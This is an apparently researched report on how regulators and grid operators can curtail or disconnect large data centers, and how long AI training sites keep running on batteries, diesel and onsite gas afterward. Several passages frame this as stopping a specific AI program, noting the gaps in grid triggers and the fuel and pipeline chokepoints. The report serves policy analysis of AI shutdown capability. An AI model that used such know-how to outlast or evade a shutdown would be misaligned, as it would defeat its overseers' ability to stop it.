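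On June 5, FERC approved a second set of SPP rules, the conditional high impact large load service. It lets a site connect before it has enough dedicated generation or before the grid upgrades for firm service are complete. Until then, SPP supplies the site with whatever transmission capacity is available. Customers agree to curtailment during grid emergencies, according to Utility Dive, and can use the service for at most seven years. Developers are supposed to obtain firm service in that time, so the sites that are easiest to curtail today should later become ordinary firm customers.

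SPP also offers a faster connection process for power plants built only to serve one of these loads, if they are no more than two substations away. This encourages new generation near data centers, but not necessarily generation that could keep supplying them after a disconnection. Power from a plant two substations away reaches the servers over the transmission grid, so opening the site's breaker cuts off that supply too, whereas an onsite plant could keep running.

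### What happened to the national rule

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads, which FERC describes as generally those above 20 MW. One proposal was to study applications faster, perhaps within 60 days, if the customer agreed to curtailment. Many in the industry expected a single set of rules for the whole country.

On June 18, 2026, FERC told each of the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify its existing tariff or propose changes. (ERCOT is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.) *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), by the law firm Willkie, explains that the orders set no single national tariff. It compares them to earlier cases in which FERC limited its exposure to litigation by working operator by operator.

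FERC's order to PJM comes close to asking for a power to disconnect large loads. FERC expressed concern that PJM's tariff does not require transmission customers to let PJM "remotely disconnect large loads when necessary to maintain reliability". The tariff also lacks terms for when PJM may do this, such as during emergencies or to prevent damage to transmission equipment. These preliminary findings covered large loads that do not share a connection with a power plant, and did not themselves give PJM the power to disconnect them.

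FERC rejected PJM's curtailment plan four months after the June order, but the two decisions are probably consistent because the measures had different purposes. The June order concerned conditions for using the transmission system, which FERC regulates. Under PJM's plan, the grid operator would have chosen which retail customers went without power when the region had too few power plants, and states have a strong claim to that decision. If this reading is right, FERC could well approve a remote switch for protecting the grid but refuse to let PJM use it to choose which customers bear a long shortage.

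PJM, New York, California and the Midcontinent operator filed their answers on November 16. New England had filed the Friday before, and SPP was due to file by November 20. PJM wants to study new load and generation together in a one-year review, while others focused on flexible demand, customers bringing their own capacity, and cost transparency (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM asked for a decision within 120 days, so its new rules are unlikely to take effect before March 2027.

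### What NERC's alert asks of grid companies

On May 4, 2026, NERC sent grid companies a Level 3 alert titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). NERC had already issued a milder alert and found that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centers and cryptocurrency mines. The new one lists seven "Essential Actions":

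1. Collect detailed technical data from these sites and model their electrical behavior.
2. Study how much of this load an area can take before voltage or frequency becomes unstable.
3. Review a site again if it grows, changes its settings or switches to a significantly different use.
4. Test the site and its equipment before it enters service.
5. Fix weaknesses on the grid side that could cause customers to lose power after routine faults, and work with sites on ride-through.
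6. Install recorders that capture how the site behaves during disturbances.
7. Set up communication with the site, and issue instructions to it when needed to prevent an emergency.

The seventh action most resembles a power to curtail. NERC says the sites should comply with these instructions, but its alert is not a reliability standard. Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3, but NERC cannot penalize them for failing to carry out the actions. Data centers had neither duty because they weren't registered with NERC. A grid company that wants to disconnect an unwilling site still needs authority from a tariff, a contract, state law or an existing reliability standard.

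NERC issued the alert after it saw sites cut their own demand, or swing it up and down, within seconds, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Texas adopted its ride-through rule to deal with such drops. PJM had such an incident on July 22, and in November it proposed its own ride-through requirements to prevent a repeat.

Registration with NERC could eventually give these instructions more force. NERC's draft criteria would cover sites of at least 20 MW that connect at 60 kilovolts or more and have over 1 MW of computing equipment. A registered site could be subject to mandatory standards, possibly including one that requires it to follow an operator's instructions.

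### Ireland requires generation to match demand

Data centers used 22 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office. The country's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, responded with the *Large Energy Users Connection Policy* in December 2025. A new data center covered by the policy must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches its requested grid demand. This capacity must participate in the wholesale electricity market, so EirGrid, the grid operator, can draw on it when supply is short.

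In an earlier direction, issued in 2021, the regulator was even more explicit about emergencies. It told the network companies to consider whether an applicant could use less grid electricity on request, including by running its own generators.

Ireland's requirement is nearly the reverse of SB 6's definition of backup generation, which excludes plants that can export to the grid. Ireland wants plants that can export because they help other customers when the data center doesn't need them. A plant at the site with equipment to run islanded could also keep every server running after EirGrid or the network company disconnects the site.

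### Great Britain's emergency disconnections

In Great Britain, the National Energy System Operator orders power cuts, and the regional distribution companies usually open the breakers. The Grid Code, the technical rulebook for everyone connected to the system, calls this demand control. If there is time, the operator warns companies that it expects to order cuts within the next 30 minutes. It can also instruct the few large customers connected directly to the transmission system.

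Some disconnections happen without an order. Relays automatically cut off blocks of customers if the frequency falls to 48.8 hertz, on a system that normally runs at 50. On August 9, 2019, they disconnected about 1.1 million customers after a lightning strike and the loss of several generators. The relays responded only to frequency, and nobody reviewed a list of sites first.

For a shortage lasting days, ministers can use the Electricity Supply Emergency Code, which provides for rotating power cuts of about three hours each. The code protects some essential sites, but an ordinary data center does not qualify for protection just because it is large or valuable.

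### China's direct control of large users

China gives officials more control over individual customers. Under the national *Power Load Management Measures* of 2023, local authorities prepare plans for "orderly power use" when other measures cannot close a shortage, and grid companies carry them out. The companies notify customers beforehand and monitor large users through a load-management system that can also cut the load of customers that do not comply.

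These Chinese plans rank customers partly by what they do. Hospitals and other essential services get priority, while officials restrict wasteful or highly polluting industries first. In the United States, by contrast, emergency rules mostly sort customers by size, voltage, contract or connection date. But the Chinese plans are still for choosing which customers to cut during an electricity shortage, not for cutting off a factory or data center because officials consider it dangerous.

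During the drought of August 2022, when its hydroelectric dams ran low, Sichuan province ordered most industrial users on its grid to stop production for six days and keep only the power they needed for safety. This was broader than an order to stop drawing from the grid, because a factory could not comply by running on a diesel generator instead. Of the measures described here, it came closest to an order to shut down computers, though it was aimed at factories.

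### The regimes compared

The table leaves out powers that FERC has rejected or that depend on a temporary federal emergency order.

| Regime | Who gives the order | Trigger | Notice | Does running onsite generation comply? | Who cuts the grid supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, paid reductions | PJM | Expected shortage | 30, 60 or 120 minutes | Yes | The customer |
| PJM, firm load shed | PJM | Shortage that earlier steps have not solved | Little or none | The utility cuts grid supply; generators may run | The utility |
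| PJM, interim service (awaiting approval) | PJM | Conditions short of an emergency | Depends on the final tariff | Yes in effect, since the limit is on grid power | The customer, with control equipment where required |
| SPP, conditional service | SPP | Grid emergency or too little transmission capacity | FERC's summary gives no fixed period | Yes in effect, since the limit is on grid power | The customer, or the transmission operator remotely |
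| Ireland | EirGrid or the network company | Shortage or local constraint | No fixed period | Yes; new sites must have generation or storage | The customer, or the network company |
| Great Britain | The system operator, or ministers in a long shortage | Shortage or low frequency | A 30-minute warning if time allows; none for relays | Cuts affect grid supply; generators may run | Usually the distribution company |
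| China | Local authorities | Shortage | Advance notice, which varies | Usually, but not if officials order production to stop | The customer, or the grid company remotely |

None of these triggers depends on what a data center's computers are doing. An operator can tell when reserves are low or a line is overloaded, but it has no reason to know whether an AI model is behaving dangerously, and the rules don't require it to find out.

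NERC's alert is a partial exception. In it, NERC asks planners to record whether a site is for AI training, running finished models or cryptocurrency mining, and to study the site again if its use changes. Training can make demand jump and drop in ways that ordinary data storage does not, so the information helps engineers predict the load. It might also help a government find the sites where companies train AI. But it describes the general use of a building, so a planner still wouldn't know which model is running there or what it is doing.

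## What keeps running after the grid connection is cut?

When a utility cuts grid power to an ordinary cloud data center, the servers keep running on backup power until the fuel runs out, but the servers at some sites built to train AI models stop.

### From grid power to diesel

At a site with full backup, the switch from the grid to diesel has five steps.

1. Sensors detect that the grid voltage has dropped. A static switch, which uses electronics instead of moving contacts, separates the servers from the faulty supply in less than a sixtieth of a second.
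2. Batteries in the UPS take over the servers.
3. The control system sends a start signal to the diesel generators, which need some time to start and reach a steady speed.
4. A transfer switch moves the building from the utility's line to the generators. It also keeps the two apart, so that the generators can't push power out onto the grid.
5. The generators supply the whole building, cooling included, and recharge the batteries.

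Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that at the start of this sequence, the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction" if the equipment works.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes two common battery layouts. In one, UPS units of 2 to 5 MW each serve a section of the building. In the other, units of 3 to 4 kW sit in individual racks. A site with 100 MW of servers would need 20 to 50 of the large units or at least 25,000 of the small ones. Instead of a battery, some data centers use a flywheel, a heavy spinning wheel that keeps a generator turning for the moment it takes a diesel engine to start.

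Cooling usually has less protection than the servers. The UPS covers the computers and perhaps some fans and pumps, but the big chillers often have no power until the generators start. Cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage dips. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that the Data Center Coalition told NERC that cooling is critical after a disturbance. If the generators fail to start, the staff may have only minutes before the servers overheat or the batteries run out.

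### Three unplanned tests in Virginia

Data centers in northern Virginia have switched to backup power on a large scale three times without anyone ordering them to. Each time, a high-voltage line failed and the data centers' own equipment disconnected them from the grid.

| Date | What failed | Load that left the grid | How the load returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2024 | A lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt line | About 1,500 MW, at about 70 data centers | Most of it by hand, after hours |
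| February 17, 2025 | A high-voltage line | About 1,500 MW by PJM's count or 1,800 MW by NERC's, at about 40 data centers | No details from PJM |
| July 22, 2026 | A conductor on a 230-kilovolt line | About 3,800 MW | Customers moved it back within 30 minutes |

The data center counts come from The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026), and the dates and PJM's megawatt figures come from PJM's account of the 2026 event. Utility Dive reported NERC's higher figure for February 2025. Smaller events are common. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC counted two losses of data center load above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many more above 100 MW.

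NERC investigated why so much load stayed off the grid for hours in 2024. Utilities often set their lines to reconnect automatically after a fault, because many faults clear by themselves. The fault in this case didn't clear, so each attempt to reconnect caused another voltage dip. There were six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. An ordinary battery UPS would have covered each dip and then returned the servers to the grid.

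But many of the data centers also had a control that counts voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, it switches the site to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid without the utility's equipment disconnecting any of it.

The July 2026 event was the largest that PJM has experienced. A fitting on the line overheated, apparently because of badly tightened bolts, and one of the conductors pulled free. This preliminary finding comes from *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), which includes slides from Dominion, the utility that owns the line. About 2,970 MW of load switched to backup power within half a minute. Losing so much load raised the voltage on the surrounding lines, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW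 to switch. (Together, the two figures somewhat exceed the 3,800 MW total.) Months earlier, Mike Bryson, a senior vice president at PJM, had told The Wall Street Journal that he worried about losing 3,000 or 5,000 MW.

Some data centers stayed connected to the grid. The two clusters involved have recorded peaks of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW, at different times, and the loss was roughly 60 percent of the sum of those peaks. Much of the remaining load probably stayed connected.

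One data center also "back fed the fault", according to Wharton, meaning current flowed from the site toward the damaged line. Isolation equipment is supposed to prevent this. Because of the risk of backfeeding, a utility crew can't be sure a line is dead just because the grid's end is open.

### Did the computers survive?

A crashed server and one running on a battery look the same on a utility's meter, because neither draws power from the grid. NERC talked with the data centers' owners and concluded that the 2024 load had moved to backup power. The owners have some interest in describing a smooth transfer, but Savalia describes the same behavior in an article that criticizes the industry's settings. Rice notes in *Utility Perspective of Large Digital Loads* that a large portion of the world's internet traffic passes through northern Virginia, so a mass crash would also have been hard to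 hide. Most of the computing therefore very likely continued, even though the sites had no warning.

A disconnection ordered by the grid operator should be easier to handle than a sudden fault. With an hour's notice, staff can start the generators, check that they run steadily and switch the building to them while the batteries are still full.

The Virginia events are much weaker evidence about how long a data center can run without the grid. A site with 48 hours of fuel would have used about 1 percent of it in the half hour that the 2026 event lasted. The wider grid also kept working in 2024 and 2026, so owners could reconnect when they were ready. A site can't reconnect while the utility holds its breaker open, and it may have to find more fuel.

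The ride-through rules in Texas and PJM's draft rules (2026) change when a site switches to backup power, but they don't remove its backup. They might lead to more of it, because a site without server batteries may need to install some to get through a dip.

### Why some AI training sites would stop

According to Bauer, the sites where load dropped in July 2024 ranged from 2 to 85 MW each. A gigawatt campus that trains AI models is a different kind of site, and its owner may have decided that full backup isn't worth the money.

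A cloud data center may run payments, medical records and websites for thousands of customers, who expect no interruptions. Nobody depends on an AI training run from one second to the next, and the run can resume from its last save. If the software saves every 30 minutes, a power cut destroys at most half an hour of work, and restarting takes some additional time. Avoiding that loss by backing up a gigawatt of load would take 400 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each, before counting spares.

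If a site has generators but no UPS for its servers, the servers lose power when the breaker opens, and staff can restart them once the generators are running. The interruption might last minutes or a few hours, depending on how quickly the cooling, network and servers come back. Only a site with no other source of power stays off until the utility reconnects it. Some owners may protect the data storage and network but not the servers, because a damaged save file would do far more harm than a lost half hour.

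It is hard to tell how common these arrangements are, because companies seldom publish how much backup a particular site has. Meier and colleagues call the lack of a server UPS typical of training sites. But a site that trains models today may also run finished models for paying users next year, which would give its owner more reason to add backup.

Contracts offer some indirect evidence. OpenAI recently agreed to cut its grid draw by up to 1 gigawatt during periods of grid stress at a planned 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia, according to CNA's *Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions*. So the company can accept temporarily losing nearly a third of the site's grid power, but the reported terms don't show whether it would pause work or switch to its own supply.

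Data centers surveyed by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, reported that they could cut their peak demand by 10 to 30 percent, though some sites run by the largest companies could cut more. On those figures, the typical operator isn't prepared to give up most of its load voluntarily.

Data center operators that expect regular disconnections have a reason to install more backup power. Entergy officials told Amazon this year that the utility would have to start taking Amazon's Mississippi data centers off the grid at peak times, according to The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*. As utilities do this more often, fewer large data centers are likely to shut down when they lose grid power.

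### How long the stored energy lasts

A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour. To find how long a store of energy will last, divide it by the load:

hours of supply = megawatt-hours stored ÷ megawatts of load

Suppose a site needs 100 MW, including cooling. Five minutes is one-twelfth of an hour, so batteries that power the whole site for five minutes must hold about 8.3 MWh. If they power only the computers, which draw about 64 MW at a site with average overhead, 5.3 MWh is enough.

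A reasonable planning figure for diesel generators is 70 gallons per megawatt-hour. A gallon of diesel holds about 40 kilowatt-hours of heat, so 70 gallons hold about 2,800. Producing 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity from that heat requires an efficiency of about 36 percent, which is ordinary for a large diesel generator. The best engines need less fuel per megawatt-hour, while engines running at light load need more.

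The 100 MW site uses 4,800 MWh in 48 hours. At 70 gallons of fuel per MWh, it needs 336,000 gallons. With engines that are 40 percent efficient, it would need about 300,000.

These times assume the site keeps everything running. A data center operator that expects a long disconnection can shut down less important machines and save the fuel for the rest. The table gives the resulting times for each kind of storage, assuming cooling demand falls with computing.

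| Storage at the site | Running at 100 MW | Running at 50 MW | Running at 25 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server batteries, 8.3 MWh | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Grid-scale battery, 400 MWh | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Diesel, 336,000 gallons | 2 days | 4 days | 8 days |

Anyone who wants to stop one particular program by waiting for the fuel to run out should probably plan for the right-hand column. The operator decides which machines to keep on, and a program that needs only a quarter of the site could run for more than a week. (Staff would have to switch off some of the generators rather than run them all at a quarter of their output, which wastes fuel.)

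### Batteries that last for hours

The 400 MWh battery in the table stores 48 times as much energy as the server batteries. A UPS covers the gap before the generators start, while a grid-scale battery can replace the generators for an afternoon or let a site stop drawing from the grid through the evening peak without burning any diesel. Batteries also help to steady onsite gas plants.

A large battery beside a data center can keep it running after a disconnection only if the battery connects on the data center's side of the open breaker and its electronics can set the site's voltage and frequency. Power from a battery on the utility's side can't reach the servers. Many batteries can only follow the grid's voltage and frequency, and they shut down when the grid is gone.

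The battery also has to be charged, which is difficult during a power shortage. An owner that uses it to avoid buying expensive power in the late afternoon may have drained most of it before the utility disconnects the site. At a quarter full, the 400 MWh battery would run the 100 MW site for one hour. While the site is disconnected, only an onsite source could recharge it.

Diesel is better suited to an outage of days, since matching 336,000 gallons of it would take 12 of these batteries. Utility Dive reports that NERC doesn't regard batteries as a solution for long, widespread grid events such as major winter storms, because their capacity is limited and they mainly hold the system steady until other power sources are available. A large battery can also fail completely, as in January 2025, when overheating during a routine test destroyed a 300 MW battery plant.

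### Refueling and blocked deliveries

The 100 MW site burns 7,000 gallons of diesel an hour. A large road tanker carries roughly 7,500 gallons, so the site needs about 22 deliveries a day to run at full load indefinitely. A gigawatt site would need about 220, or one every six or seven minutes around the clock. Deliveries at that rate would be difficult even on a normal day, and they seem implausible on icy roads during a winter emergency.

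Partial deliveries still help a good deal:

hours of supply = gallons stored ÷ (gallons burned per hour − gallons delivered per hour)

If trucks bring 3,500 gallons an hour to the 100 MW site, its 336,000 gallons last 96 hours instead of 48. If the site also cuts its load in half, it burns only what the trucks bring, and the tanks stay full. The physical limit is then engine breakdowns and maintenance. Air permits may also set a legal cap on running hours, as they do for backup orders in Texas, though the engines could physically run past it.

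Blocking fuel deliveries would again limit how long the site can run, but only once the stored fuel runs out. Suppose the utility disconnects the site on Monday at noon, trucks keep the tanks full, and officials stop the trucks on Wednesday at noon. At full load, the site runs until Friday at noon, because full tanks last 48 hours from the last delivery. At quarter load, it runs until Thursday of the following week. If officials had stopped the trucks on Monday, the site would have had two days less at either load.

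Competition for fuel could have a similar effect even if no one blocks a road. In October the Department of Energy issued an emergency order under which PJM could direct data centers and other large customers to switch to backup generation, according to The National's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026). The department said the country had 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, a figure that doesn't separate data centers from other customers. If all of it burned diesel at 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, it would use 2.45 million gallons an hour, or more than 300 tanker loads. A site that normally gets fuel easily might find every supplier busy in a regional emergency, when hospitals and water plants need diesel too.

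## Do onsite gas plants put a data center beyond the grid operator's reach?

A data center that relies on stored diesel can run for days after a utility disconnects it. With its own gas plant and a working pipeline, it can run for as long as its equipment works. If the site never connected to the grid, the grid operator can't open a breaker or order a utility to cut it off. But the site still depends on outsiders, especially the company that delivers its gas.

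### Why developers build their own plants

Developers build onsite plants mainly because connecting to the grid can take years. In northern Virginia, it can take as long as seven, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey of 59 US projects that plan to generate their own power. Michael Thomas, who wrote the survey, runs Cleanview, a company that tracks power and data center projects. The utility AEP Ohio signed no new data center agreements between March 2023 and July 2025.

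Waiting for power costs a data center developer a lot of revenue. Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius, which rents out AI computing, $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in Vineland, New Jersey, or $11.6 million per megawatt per year. Crusoe, which builds data centers for OpenAI and others, ordered 29 gas turbines of 42 MW each for $1.25 billion, or about $1 million per megawatt. At the Vineland price, about five weeks of revenue would cover the turbines, excluding installation and fuel. A developer can therefore afford a very inefficient power plant if it provides power two years sooner.

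Curtailment laws may also encourage data centers to generate power onsite. Thomas suggests that SB 6, which he calls a "kill switch" law, sped up this move in Texas. It is hard to tell how much, since the state's plentiful gas and permissive regulators also favor onsite generation.

Most of these plants burn natural gas. The large, efficient turbines that utilities buy have waiting lists of several years, so data center developers buy reciprocating engines, which have pistons like a truck's, or smaller turbines derived from jet engines. Others order fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction without burning it.

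### How much onsite capacity exists

Very little of this capacity runs today, and counts of what is planned differ widely. Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects, found 189 gigawatts of US gas capacity in development to power data centers directly (Martos 2026). In March, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported a worldwide count by the research firm BloombergNEF.

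| Count | What it covers | Operating | Under construction | Planned, including construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | Onsite gas at data centers worldwide | 2 GW | 7.5 GW | 114 GW |
| Thomas, mid-2026 | Behind-the-meter generation at US data centers | 2 GW | 1.1 GW | 87 GW |
| Martos, August 2026 | US gas plants built mainly for data centers | Not part of this count | 16.9 GW | 189 GW |

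Part of the gap comes from definitions. Martos includes plants dedicated to data centers even if they are not behind the meter, and some of those may deliver power over the public grid. Thomas's 1.1 GW seems to cover only sites where work on the power plant itself has started. He gives a separate figure of about 7.8 GW for projects where the data center is under construction.

Developers won't build everything they announce. More than half of the data center projects that Martos counted do not name a turbine or engine manufacturer. Human Progress' *US Data Centers Are Driving a Surge in Gas Fired Power Projects* repeats Thomas's estimate that about 30 percent of proposed US gas projects have historically reached operation. At that rate, about 57 of the 189 GW would come online, still more than 25 times what runs now. Thomas expects about 3 GW by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW a year later.

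### Colossus in Memphis and Southaven

Three quarters of the operating US capacity in Thomas's count belongs to xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded and SpaceX now owns. Its Colossus 1 and 2 data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, together had 1,498 MW of gas turbines in mid-2026.

The plant for Colossus 2 is in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data center and across the state line, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. Mississippi therefore regulates the plant's emissions, although the computers are in another state. In March 2026 Mississippi permitted a permanent plant there with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity. SpaceX's president has promised to make this plant the supercomputer's "primary source" of power, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. xAI is running temporary turbines until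 the permanent plant is ready, and has agreed to remove 69 of them by about mid-2027.

Colossus 2 opened in January 2026 and apparently ran on the Southaven turbines for most of the year. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federally owned utility, has now connected the site to the grid (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). Musk said the connection would provide almost a gigawatt of additional power, but TVA did not confirm a figure. Two further buildings would raise the site's capacity from 1.2 GW to 1.7 GW.

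The Memphis hub also has 720 Tesla Megapacks, which are batteries the size of a shipping container, according to a July satellite image described in Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. Thomas's figures for another site imply about 3.85 MWh per Megapack, so 720 would hold roughly 2,800 MWh. If full and able to discharge fast enough, they could run a 1,200 MW load for a little over two hours.

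### Stargate in Abilene

Stargate is OpenAI's data center program with Oracle and other partners. At its site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe finished ten turbines with 360 MW of capacity in January 2026, and Thomas reports that it plans a total of about 1 GW there. The turbines let OpenAI start large training runs before the full grid connection was ready. As the grid supply grows and proves reliable, the turbines can become backup.

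The eight buildings of the Abilene campus are meant to draw about 1.2 GW. With only the ten turbines running, the grid would have to supply about 840 MW of that at full load, and most of the computers would lose power if ERCOT cut the site off. After Crusoe installs the rest of the turbines, most of the computers could keep running through a cutoff.

### Campuses with no grid connection

Joule Capital Partners is developing a data center campus in Millard County, Utah, that will have no utility connection. It has ordered 4 GW of Caterpillar gas engines and plans to install 1,100 MWh of batteries. Thomas reports that 455 MW of equipment should be available by late 2026, but that the buildings won't be ready until 2027. Joule had not signed a tenant at the time of the report. Its plan to reach 12 GW by 2032 is best treated as an ambition.

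The Monarch campus in West Virginia, also off-grid, is further along commercially. Microsoft and the computing company Nscale have signed a deal for 1.35 GW of its first phase, and the developer expects power in 2027. Nobody has run this many Caterpillar engines at a single site before.

A smaller data center, run by Vantage Data Centers in Sterling, Virginia, has already been operating entirely on eight onsite turbines totaling 132 MW since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The local utility had told Vantage to expect to wait many years for a grid connection, and Vantage still plans to connect eventually.

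Thomas regards "grid later", in which a data center starts off-grid and connects afterward, as the most striking pattern in his survey. Meta's data center in El Paso will run off-grid on 813 small generators for its first five years, after which the local utility will probably seek to connect the plant to its grid. Another Meta site, in Bowling Green, Ohio, has an off-grid gas plant but is within a few hundred feet of a large substation. Many of the sites whose power a grid operator can't cut now may therefore be on its grid in five years, with their gas plants still in place.

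### What it takes to run without the grid

An islanded site has to do for itself what hundreds of power plants do together on a public grid.

An off-grid data center needs spare generators because it can't draw power from the grid when one fails. If it relies on a single 400 MW turbine, it loses power whenever that turbine stops. With twenty-two 20 MW units, it can lose two and still serve a 400 MW load. This is one reason developers like small turbines and engines.

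An off-grid plant also has to be able to start without outside power, which engineers call black start. A gas turbine needs electricity for its starter motor, pumps and controls before it produces any. A grid-connected turbine gets that electricity from other plants, but an off-grid one needs a battery or a small generator that starts by itself. Thomas notes that Caterpillar's engines can start in less than ten seconds without additional equipment.

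The hardest part is matching the plant's output to demand. During AI training, hundreds of thousands of chips start and stop calculating in unison, so demand can jump by hundreds of megawatts and fall again within seconds. A large grid has enough energy in its spinning rotors to limit the effect on frequency. If demand suddenly rises by 100 MW at an islanded plant whose rotors hold 2,000 megawatt-seconds, the frequency starts to fall at 60 × 100 ÷ (2 × 2,000), or 1.5 hertz per second. That is ten times as fast as in the earlier example of a public grid that lost a 1,000 MW plant.

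Caterpillar's engines, among the fastest gas equipment available, take about seven seconds to go from zero to full load. Batteries respond in milliseconds, so they handle the swings in load while the engines run steadily. The batteries must be "grid-forming", able to set voltage and frequency on their own, to keep the site's isolated power system stable when the engines falter.

### Broken cranks and cracked turbines

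In 2026, Malik reported in Bloomberg that AI computing was wearing out onsite gas engines and turbines far sooner than their owners expected. Her report drew on interviews with more than three dozen people in the power and data center industries. Several said that cranks had broken off small gas engines at data centers. One unnamed person said that turbines at Colossus had cracked and that batteries were added later to reduce the strain. SpaceX did not respond to Malik's questions. The head of GeoPura, a hydrogen company, described cracked turbines at much smaller data centers in Britain.

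The Uptime Institute, which advises on data center reliability, and others told Malik that batteries were wearing out too, and that some operators had replaced them within months or even weeks. A person involved in financing data centers said that some sites were running closer to 80 percent of the time than the 100 percent their owners had assumed. At 80 percent, a site would lose about 73 days of operation a year.

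These accounts call for some caution because the claim about Colossus rests on one person, and several of the people Malik quotes by name sell equipment that smooths out power swings. Still, almost all of her interviewees said that the physical stress was evident, and one developer, Joulent, has added engineering time to its schedule in response. Joulent is building a 2.67 GW campus in West Texas with Chevron and now expects to deliver power in 2028 instead of 2027.

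Data center operators can also reduce the swings in power demand with software that gives the chips meaningless calculations whenever the real work pauses. This wastes electricity but reduces strain on the engines.

### How much computing survives a disconnection

For a site with both a gas plant and a grid connection, a simple rule gives an upper limit:

surviving share of computing ≤ firm onsite capacity ÷ demand

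Firm capacity is the power a plant can reliably supply even when some units are out for repair. A 1,000 MW campus with 600 MW of firm capacity can keep at most 60 percent of its computing running after the utility cuts grid power. If the 600 MW is instead the total capacity of twelve 50 MW units, one of which is usually out for repair, the firm capacity is 550 MW and the limit falls to 55 percent.

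The table applies the rule to the sites above. It treats all installed capacity as firm, so the true limits are somewhat lower.

| Site | Onsite capacity | Demand | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, with its first ten turbines | 360 MW | 1,200 MW | 30% |
| Abilene, with all the gas capacity that Crusoe plans | About 1,000 MW | 1,200 MW | 83% |
| Colossus 2, with its permanent plant and two more buildings | 1,200 MW | 1,700 MW | 71% |
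| Vantage in Virginia, on its own plant today | Enough for the whole load | Up to 132 MW | 100% |

The actual share can be far below the limit, or even zero. Suppose the 1,000 MW campus draws 400 MW from the grid when the breaker opens without warning. The onsite plant is then 400 MW short of demand. If the plant's rotors hold 2,400 megawatt-seconds, the frequency falls at 5 hertz per second, and protective equipment will probably trip the generators within a second. To avoid this, the site has to drop 400 MW of computers almost instantly or cover the gap with batteries. With an hour's notice, staff could shut down the less important machines first and lose nothing else.

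As with stored diesel, the data center's operator chooses which computers stay on, so an AI model that needed only half of the campus could keep running on the 600 MW.

### The gap in the law

The curtailment powers in Texas and elsewhere mostly work through the utility that serves the customer, and a permanently islanded site has no such utility. According to a June 2026 ERCOT announcement in Texas Energy Report (2026), "truly islanded" sites would generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, though they may still have to register with the PUCT. SB 6's backup order and load-shed protocol are written for grid-connected sites, as are NERC's draft criteria for registering data centers.

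Some legislatures have made it easier to build such sites. The Utah law described earlier lets a private supplier serve a large customer away from the utility's system. In 2025, New Hampshire passed a related law for off-grid electricity providers, and West Virginia passed one for private microgrids in designated districts.

A federal bill would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives Act of 2026* (2026), or DATA Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January, would create a new category called the "consumer-regulated electric utility". To qualify, a supplier must meet several conditions:

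- It starts after the bill becomes law.
- It serves only new loads that no retail supplier served before.
- It has no connection to any other electric system, even for backup.

A qualifying supplier would be exempt from the Federal Power Act, including its reliability standards, and from other federal regulation on matters under FERC or the Secretary of Energy. Read literally, the exemption would probably also put the supplier beyond the Energy Department's emergency orders. JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* points out that the bill removes regulation, even though the new category has "regulated" in its name.

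The exemption would end immediately if the supplier connected to the grid. Colossus 2 and Abilene could not use it, and a site that planned to run off-grid for five years and then connect would have it only for those five years. The bill does not change the Clean Air Act, and it exempts the electricity supplier but not the pipeline company that delivers its gas.

The DATA Act isn't law. It went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced, and PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *DATA Act of 2026*, still listed it as "Introduced" in June. Representative Nick Begich introduced the House version in April, and it also went to committee. Both bills will lapse if neither passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

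### The gas pipeline

Onsite gas puts a data center beyond the grid operator's reach, but others could still cut its power by stopping the gas supply, because the plant needs an enormous amount of fuel every day and can store very little of it.

Take a plant that delivers 500 MW around the clock. It produces 12 million kilowatt-hours a day. Smaller turbines and engines need about 9,000 British thermal units (Btu) of heat for each kilowatt-hour, so the plant needs 108 billion Btu. A cubic foot of natural gas holds about 1,030 Btu:

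12,000,000 × 9,000 ÷ 1,030 ≈ 105 million cubic feet of gas a day

Only a pipeline can practically deliver enough gas to power a large data center. If someone closes a valve near the site, the gas left downstream will probably last only minutes. The batteries might then carry the load for an hour or two. In this respect a gas-powered site is easier to stop than one with diesel tanks, which can run for two days or more after the last delivery.

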